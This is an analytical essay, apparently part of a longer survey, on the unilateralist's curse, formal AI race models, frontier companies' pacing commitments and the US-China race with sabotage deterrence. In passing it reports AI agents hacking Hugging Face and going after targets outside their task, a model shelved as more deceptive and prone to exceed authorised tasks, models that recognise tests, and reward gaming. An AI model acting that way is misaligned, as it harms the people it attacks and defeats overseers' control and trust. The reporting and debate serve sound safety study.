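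In their model, several actors could each take some step that would affect everyone, and one is enough to make it happen. The step has a true value V, which is negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V, so each actor makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that at least one of N independent actors goes ahead is

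1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the step is worth −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor then wrongly goes ahead if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

| Actors who could take the step | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The actors' estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic actor decides whether the step is taken. Bostrom and his co-authors compare this with an auction, where the winner often overpays because the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. The problem grows when the step is harder to judge. If the errors are twice as large, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead rises from 58 to 84 per cent.

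One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Another example closely resembles a race to build AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an immensely powerful explosion, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that the Germans were working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

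### Who should decide?

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which actors reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to remove the bias. They described three ways to follow it.

- The actors can share their information and reasoning until they agree.
- Each actor can allow for the curse privately, by asking what the step is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful.
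- The actors can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a vote.

The second method works even if the actors cannot communicate. In the paper's example, where good and bad steps are equally common, each of four actors should go ahead only if their own estimate of the step's value is above 1. The chance that at least one of them takes a step worth −1 then falls from 50 to 9 per cent, while the chance for a step worth +1 falls only from almost 100 to 94 per cent.

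Calculating the results for five actors under different rules shows how much the choice of rule matters.

| Rule | A step worth −1 goes ahead | A step worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One actor, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | Almost 0% | 42% |

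Requiring everyone to agree biases a group toward inaction as much as letting anyone act biases it toward action. Bostrom and his co-authors call this spoiling, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. An agreement to stop work on superintelligence has the same problem, because it may fail if a single capable country or company refuses to join. The curse can therefore affect AI in two ways, since one optimist can start a dangerous project and one opponent can block the agreement that would have prevented it.

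Requiring unanimity may still make sense when only one of the two possible mistakes is permanent. If the world wrongly delays a safe superintelligence, it can usually vote again the following year, but it cannot reverse an extinction caused by building an unsafe one.

A vote also raises the question of who should take part. If only those able to take the step can vote, the result may favour it too much, because people who thought it was a bad idea never developed the ability. A vote among AI companies would have this problem. Bostrom and colleagues recognised it and left open whether everyone affected should vote.

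### When the model misleads

Under the model's assumptions, not acting is worth exactly zero, and the actors disagree only about the facts. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against the principle of conformity with historical examples of people who did great good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. Its author thinks people are already under strong pressure to conform, so another reason to hold back would mainly slow progress.

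The paper itself discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought he should not leak them, so a vote among them would have kept the documents secret. Commenters under the essay replied that such cases do not fit the model, because many of the officials had taken part in what the documents revealed and were not judging only by the common good. This objection weakens Ellsberg's case as evidence against the model, but it also limits the model's use for AI, because companies and governments have money and power at stake as well as opinions about the common good.

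Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepted the theory and asked where it matters in practice. A scientist who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because later trials will probably expose the mistake. He thought people most need to allow for the curse when a disaster would be rare but extreme, when regulation is weak, and when a technology is new. He thought future AI met all three conditions.

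The model also assumes that actors make independent errors, whereas AI researchers often share assumptions. If half the variance of each error is shared, the chance that one of five actors takes the harmful step falls from 58 to 41 per cent. But the chance that they go ahead after averaging their estimates rises from about 1 per cent to 10 per cent, so sharing estimates becomes less useful.

In the model, the step also has the same value whoever takes it. The Singularity Institute disagreed, since it thought a superintelligence from a careful team would be good and one from a careless team terrible. If that is true, a team cannot decide whether to go ahead by counting how many others have held back. It still has reason to allow for the curse when it judges its own care, because among many teams that believe they are careful enough, the one that goes ahead is likely to have overestimated its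 care.

### How a race wears away safety

The curse arises from honest mistakes. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) considered teams that understand the danger but still cut their precautions because they want to win.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability matters most when µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can gain a lot by taking risks.

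A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level at least 0.3 below the leader's. If hostility is 1, the second team gets nothing from losing, so it will try to win whenever the leader's safety is above 0.3. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If hostility is 0.5, the second team gets half the value of the leader's success even if it loses. When the leader's safety is 0.6, that half is worth 0.3, the same as the second team could get by winning at a safety level of 0.3. The leader can therefore keep its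 safety at 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 per cent.

When no team knows even its own capability, all n teams choose the same safety level, which is the lower of µ/(en) and 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are. But the cut does harm only if that team wins, which has a probability of 1/n, so each team has less reason to be careful when there are more teams.

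Using the paper's formulas with µ equal to 2, so that the largest possible gap in skill counts for twice as much as giving up every precaution, the risk of disaster is:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

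The risk is higher when teams know where they stand, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble and a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to cut its precautions. Teams have neither reason when nobody knows where they stand.

Sometimes, though, the risk is lower when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, hostility of 0.5 and µ equal to 1, the risk is 56 per cent if the teams know only their own capabilities but 42 per cent if they know each other's. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 10 and hostility is 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because a weak team that gambles is then less likely to win.

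The model gives some support to Critch's objection. A group that plans to disable its rivals gives them a reason to see its victory as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, raising hostility from 0.5 to 1 among five teams increases the risk from 20 to 60 per cent. A team that joins to make the race safer can also increase the danger, unless it keeps its precautions when rivals drop theirs. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

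### What the race model leaves out

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or hostility on these scales and the model simplifies the race. It assumes that complete safety is possible, that only the first AI matters, and that the teams choose their precautions once and cannot make agreements. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. In the online discussion *AI arms race*, one participant thought developers might need some kinds of safety to make their AI work at all, and another suggested adding a government regulator. But needing a working product gives developers little reason to prevent failures that appear only when an AI is powerful enough to escape control.

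Later researchers changed several of these assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) added a promise by developers to give away much of any enormous profit, which makes losing the race less bad, and found many cases in which firms would gain by making the promise. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examined similar questions for two states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) combines the race with the unilateralist's curse and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome.

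*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change their speed at any time. The danger grows as the leading firm's AI moves further beyond what safety research can handle. If the danger is low enough and the firms discount the future enough, they always race. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or holding back can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research makes holding back easier to sustain, but racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

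*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep holding back, which is nearly the reverse of the 2013 result about information. In the 2013 model, teams cannot make agreements, so a team can use information about a rival only to decide whether to gamble. When firms can respond to one another over time, each can slow down on condition that the other does, but only if it can see whether the other has slowed down. Armstrong and colleagues had noticed part of this, and warned in a footnote that secrecy could prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

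## Companies that joined the race to make it safer, 2010 to 2026

In 2008 Shane Legg argued that the first powerful AI would probably come from a project that had not solved safety. Two years later he, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build AGI. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which followed, also feared the technology they set out to build, and they started each company partly in response to the earlier ones.

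### What the founders said

In a 2011 interview Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. Hassabis wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He later said he had imagined slowing down as DeepMind's systems neared a dangerous level, so that scientists could examine them in minute detail. A company can slow down without being overtaken only if it has a comfortable lead. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, but in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had rejected the founders' long-running request for more independence.

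OpenAI began as a response to Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first, and proposed a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. In the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman gave a reason for wanting an alternative to Google but said much less about why the new laboratory would be safer.

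To limit the harm a race could do, OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the charter also said OpenAI had to stay at the cutting edge, because arguing for safety from outside would not be enough. OpenAI would therefore keep racing until it judged that a rival deserved its help. The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, when the board that had just dismissed Altman approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic about a merger, according to The Information. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days.

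By then Altman had a further argument for starting early. In a February 2023 essay on planning for AGI, he wrote that it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He thought an early start would leave less spare computing power for a sudden leap, and gradual releases would give people time to adapt. The point about spare computing power was Bostrom's, and Altman used it as a reason to build. But ChatGPT set off an enormous investment in chips, and a year after the essay the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to make more. A race that uses every available chip leaves no spare computing power for a sudden leap, but it can still bring the rapid change Altman hoped to avoid.

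Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They reasoned that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need such models to study, and somebody has to pay to train them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a wider aim of making other companies' models safer too. Anthropic would publish its safety methods and attract talented people by behaving responsibly, which would push its competitors to match it. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

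In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company had "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. The founders planned to advance as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. In nearly the opposite of Altman's gradual releases, they would sell nothing until they had built it, so that customers could not hurry them. This plan removes one reason to cut corners on safety, but it would also leave the public no weaker version to learn from. By November 2025 Sutskever was giving more weight to gradual release, because people struggle to prepare for something they have not seen.

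### The argument they share

The companies disagree about how to release AI, but their reasons for existing have a common core:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not we do.
2. We are more careful than the others.
3. A company at the front can influence how everyone else builds it.
4. The world is therefore safer if we join the race and keep up.

The plan to join the race and make it safer closely resembles the Singularity Institute's plan for a small, careful team, except that a company must also earn money. The companies accept that the method matters a great deal, and use that as their reason for going ahead without asking anyone.

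Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion can be false. Suppose the existing builders' AI has a 30 per cent risk of disaster, while a new company's AI has a 20 per cent risk and a 25 per cent chance of being finished first. If the new company's arrival changes nobody's behaviour, the overall risk falls to 27.5 per cent. If the extra competition makes the others hurry and raises their risk to 34 per cent, the overall risk rises to 30.5 per cent. If the new company's example instead lowers their risk to 26 per cent, the overall risk falls to 24.5 per cent. A company that will probably not win can easily affect the overall risk more by changing its rivals' behaviour than by being careful itself.

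### Would somebody have built it anyway?

Altman had good evidence for this in 2015, since DeepMind was already at work inside Google. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take something like a worldwide surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They cited falling costs and the rapidly growing number of builders.

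OpenAI did much to increase the number of companies in the race. Its former staff founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI in 2023. OpenAI also hurried Google, which had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, out of general release before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported, Google's managers had declared a "code red". Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". Google launched a rival chatbot in March 2023 and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in April.

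Anthropic at first tried to avoid speeding up the race. It finished training its first Claude model in 2022 but held it back until March 2023, after ChatGPT had come out. According to the New York Times, OpenAI released ChatGPT partly because its executives feared that a competitor would release a chatbot first. Holding Claude back therefore did not delay chatbots in general.

Some people had also understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a discussion post about a model Anthropic launched in June 2024, reports that Amodei had given the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never firmly promised this in public, and the new model beat OpenAI's best public model on many tests. Amodei now accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

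The world might have had these systems even if these companies had not joined the race. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and other people would probably have discovered what larger versions could do. But the argument for joining also depends on how soon that would have happened. If a company's entry brings superintelligence forward by five years, the company has taken away five years of safety research that could have been done first.

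### Is each company more careful than the rest?

Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, writes that each American company believes it must win the race because only it will use the technology morally. Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, rejects this and thinks none of them is ready to build AI safely. At most one company can be the most careful, and the unilateralist's curse is another reason to distrust such beliefs.

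Some critics suspect that the founders' warnings are only advertising. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* replies that several leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell, and that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but it doesn't show that they judge their own precautions well.

In July 2025, graders for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. A company's small lead over its rivals does little good if all of them fall far short of what building superintelligence safely requires.

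The people who know the precautions best have often left in protest. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Benton thought Anthropic had avoided an equally severe incident partly by luck.

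### Does being in front bring influence?

The best evidence for influence is the spread of safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and promised to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI followed within about two months. Amodei also says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies usually then took more interest in those practices.

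But pressure from rivals can also weaken a company's safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. Under that reasoning, a company's promise to stop depends on what its rivals do, even though the promise was meant to influence them.

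Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, cites this concession in arguing against him. A company that races to superintelligence to set an example encourages others to copy both the racing and the example, and Mowshowitz thinks the example is still badly inadequate. If a company in second place has most of the influence it would have in first, the case for being first depends on whether the additional influence justifies the extra haste.

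### From "no time to lose" to "we must slow the pace"

In early 2026, Amodei published a long essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*. He described the dangers of terrorism, tyranny, mass unemployment and AI that pursues its own aims. But he argued that nobody could realistically stop the technology, because other companies would continue if one stopped, and authoritarian states would continue even if every company in the democracies stopped.

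The essay's last line, "We have no time to lose," appalled the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) praises Amodei for speaking openly about the risks, but accuses him of dismissing rather than answering the main argument for expecting disaster, which is that almost any goal gives a superintelligence reasons to gain power and resist being switched off. Amodei had replied that people who do not build AI every day underestimate how often tidy theories about it turn out wrong. This reply has some merit, because AI has repeatedly surprised theorists. But if nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, that is no reason to expect it to be safe. Häggström wanted Amodei to explain what he had seen in the laboratory that made disaster less likely.

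Häggström also objected that nobody had agreed to take the risk. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though he does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25 per cent. He can believe this and still think his company reduces the risk, but the people exposed to that risk might reasonably want to check his reasoning.

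By September, Amodei wanted AI development to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together like a fanatical group, going after targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over computers across the whole internet. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement.

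He still thought the pause many people called for in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models are far more informative, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a sound reason to save a pause for when researchers can learn the most from it, but stopping costs much more by then. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it, so the company must pay more than $400 billion whether or not it pauses.

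### What the companies gave up

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the model because it fell short in alignment tests, citing a Wall Street Journal report that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is evidence that a company in a race will sometimes hold back a flagship product. However, OpenAI made that decision alone, by its own standards, and could have chosen to release the model.

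Bengio's letter appeared on 8 October and asked people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. One objection is that the companies will be less careful without them. Bengio grants that staff have information and resources that outsiders lack, but thinks their work is not slowing the race enough to justify staying. The case for staying rests on the same argument as the case for founding Anthropic, that the work will go on anyway and careful people should be doing it. That argument also applies in part to Bengio, who founded LawZero, a nonprofit, to build a safer kind of AI and describes it as running its own race. However, LawZero has no shareholders and does not need to sell the next model.

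On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the research and advocacy group Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, they included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

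On 30 November Amodei published his second essay on pacing, defending Anthropic's strategy and announcing several voluntary steps. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had moved more than 100 employees to alignment and security. It would also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research into making later models more capable. Amodei wanted a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days.

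Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume. The post accepts that the delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That makes the delay more than an empty gesture, though it gave investors little reason to worry.

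Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei did not explain how the company would discover this. The promise is weak because Amodei named no evidence that would trigger it.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

On the same day OpenAI called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Altman wrote that he loved technological acceleration but loved people more, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

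OpenAI wanted to define the limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, before developers teach it to solve problems or act as an assistant. A tester shows the model some text and records the probability it gave to each word that came next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as though the model had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

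Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's record of loss in November. A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it also captures training methods that get more from the same chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, and many took far fewer.

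Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's record and offering to collaborate. He also thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives figures that he used to compare OpenAI's models:

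| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Score on a general index of ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) similarly reports little difference in this first stage of training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore have permitted nearly everything OpenAI achieved before 2026.

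Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it might stay within the limit. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none, though weaker than other ways of slowing down.

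His most worrying objection is that the limit could make AI less safe. Companies that could not improve the first stage would rely more on reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise a score instead of doing what its users want. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models scored lower for misalignment than its smaller ones, with 2.67 for Fable 5.2 and 3.19 for Haiku 5.5. However, Kaplan cautioned that models have become better at recognising tests, so a lower score may partly reflect a model behaving well because it has recognised the test.

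OpenAI focused on the first stage because a model with stronger basic training can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. For the same reason, OpenAI wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. Kaplan partly agreed with this reasoning but preferred a mixture of ability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next. This mixture would be harder to cheat than a single number, but also harder for rivals to agree on, because they would have to settle how much each part counts.

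### What a few months now amount to

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's estimate in early 2025 had been about seven months. The difference changes what a lead or a pause is worth:

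| Lead or pause | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5% | 9% |
| 6 weeks | 15% | 30% |
| 90 days | 34% | 77% |
| 6 months | 81% | 3.2 times as long |
| 1 year | 3.3 times as long | 10 times as long |

While Anthropic waits six weeks, a rival that keeps working at this rate could go from ten-hour tasks to thirteen-hour ones. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead by waiting that long. Its models could handle tasks about 78 per cent longer than its rival's, but it would have only three months for safety work before the rival caught up. Hassabis's old idea of slowing down near the end requires a lead long enough to do that work.

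METR's estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles is more certain than its estimates of the lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The tests also favour tasks that a computer can mark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with figures from inside OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October. A six-month lead on METR's tests may therefore be a much smaller lead in ordinary work.

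A lead could also start to grow by itself if the leader's AI does more of the company's research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and judged that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If that is right, the 14-day wait only briefly restrains the main source of the speed-up.

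Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster.

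## The race between states, 2023 to 2026

The companies' argument for racing has a national version, in which the careless rival is a foreign power. The stakes are higher because a country that loses a race to superintelligence might lose its independence. Restraint is also harder, since a government can regulate the companies on its territory, but no higher authority can regulate the United States and China.

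### The case for beating China

In 2023 some advocates of speed rejected caution on principle. That October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented were a form of murder. An online movement called effective accelerationism made a similar argument. Andreessen's argument is Yudkowsky's old one about daily deaths, except that Andreessen counts the deaths from delay and ignores any from AI. In an essay published in June 2023, he had also called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all.

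Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, developed the point about China in his online essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues roughly as follows.

1. Superintelligence is probably only a few years away.
2. A country that leads by a year or more will be able to defeat any other, including one with nuclear weapons.
3. A dictatorship with that power could dominate the world, and no revolt could overthrow it.
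4. China will compete in earnest once its leaders understand this.
5. A treaty would not hold, because either side could break it and win within months.
6. The United States and its allies must therefore get there first, by a wide margin.

Aschenbrenner supported the second step with the example of the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would give at least as large an advantage as the coalition had.

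Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however. Aschenbrenner thought that better sensors could find submarines and that millions of tiny drones could disable a rival's missiles. A state would have to build and deploy those drones before its rival noticed. The political scientist James Fearon also argues that countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead could spend six months on alignment and still win. A two-month lead would be too short for that. But he thought China could easily steal the American companies' methods and finished models. If so, an American project that speeds up before it secures its secrets will speed up China's too, and may gain no lead.

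Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept limits on dangerous AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. But China would have most reason to attack just before an American victory, and little reason to believe a promise that nobody could enforce afterwards. Aschenbrenner saw the first problem and hoped the offer itself would prevent an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want strict safety rules.

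In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members approved. The commission defined AGI partly as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. It wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which gives a project national priority for supplies. Neither measure dealt with keeping the AI under control. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China.

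The same reasoning counts against a pause. When campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. This is a fair objection to one country stopping alone, but it is weaker against an agreement that binds both the United States and China, which much of the later argument is about.

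### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI before it could succeed. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

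*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may by default end up in a standoff, each threatening to sabotage the other's AI projects, and describes how the sabotage could escalate. A state could begin with cyberattacks, go on to corrupt a rival's models, and in an extreme case destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. The threat alone might persuade each country to avoid provocative projects.

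Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter states from racing. The RAND Corporation's Iskander Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose winning is worth 100, and both stopping and suffering sabotage are worth 0. Even with a 90 per cent chance of sabotage, racing is worth 10 on average, so the state will race unless the attempt itself has drawbacks that outweigh this gain.

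Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the attempt would be expensive and would risk further escalation. The state would have to protect enormous data centres, which give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They also think the threat could steer the project away from the most dangerous methods, even without stopping it. Their main example is AI research with no humans involved, which could produce a superintelligence before rivals had time to react.

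That line would be hard to police. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned that the final stage could take only days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years. AI is also approaching the line gradually, since it already speeds up research at Anthropic while people direct it. A foreign government would have to judge from spies' reports when people's role had become too small.

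The triple-risk paper doubts that China or the United States would start a war with a nuclear power over computing that its owner called harmless, but also notes that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. A deterrent that might fail because nobody dares to use it, and might also cause a nuclear war, is a poor permanent arrangement. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves see MAIM as a way to gain some years for countries to agree on inspections. Their best point is that the race creates the danger of sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy.

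### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

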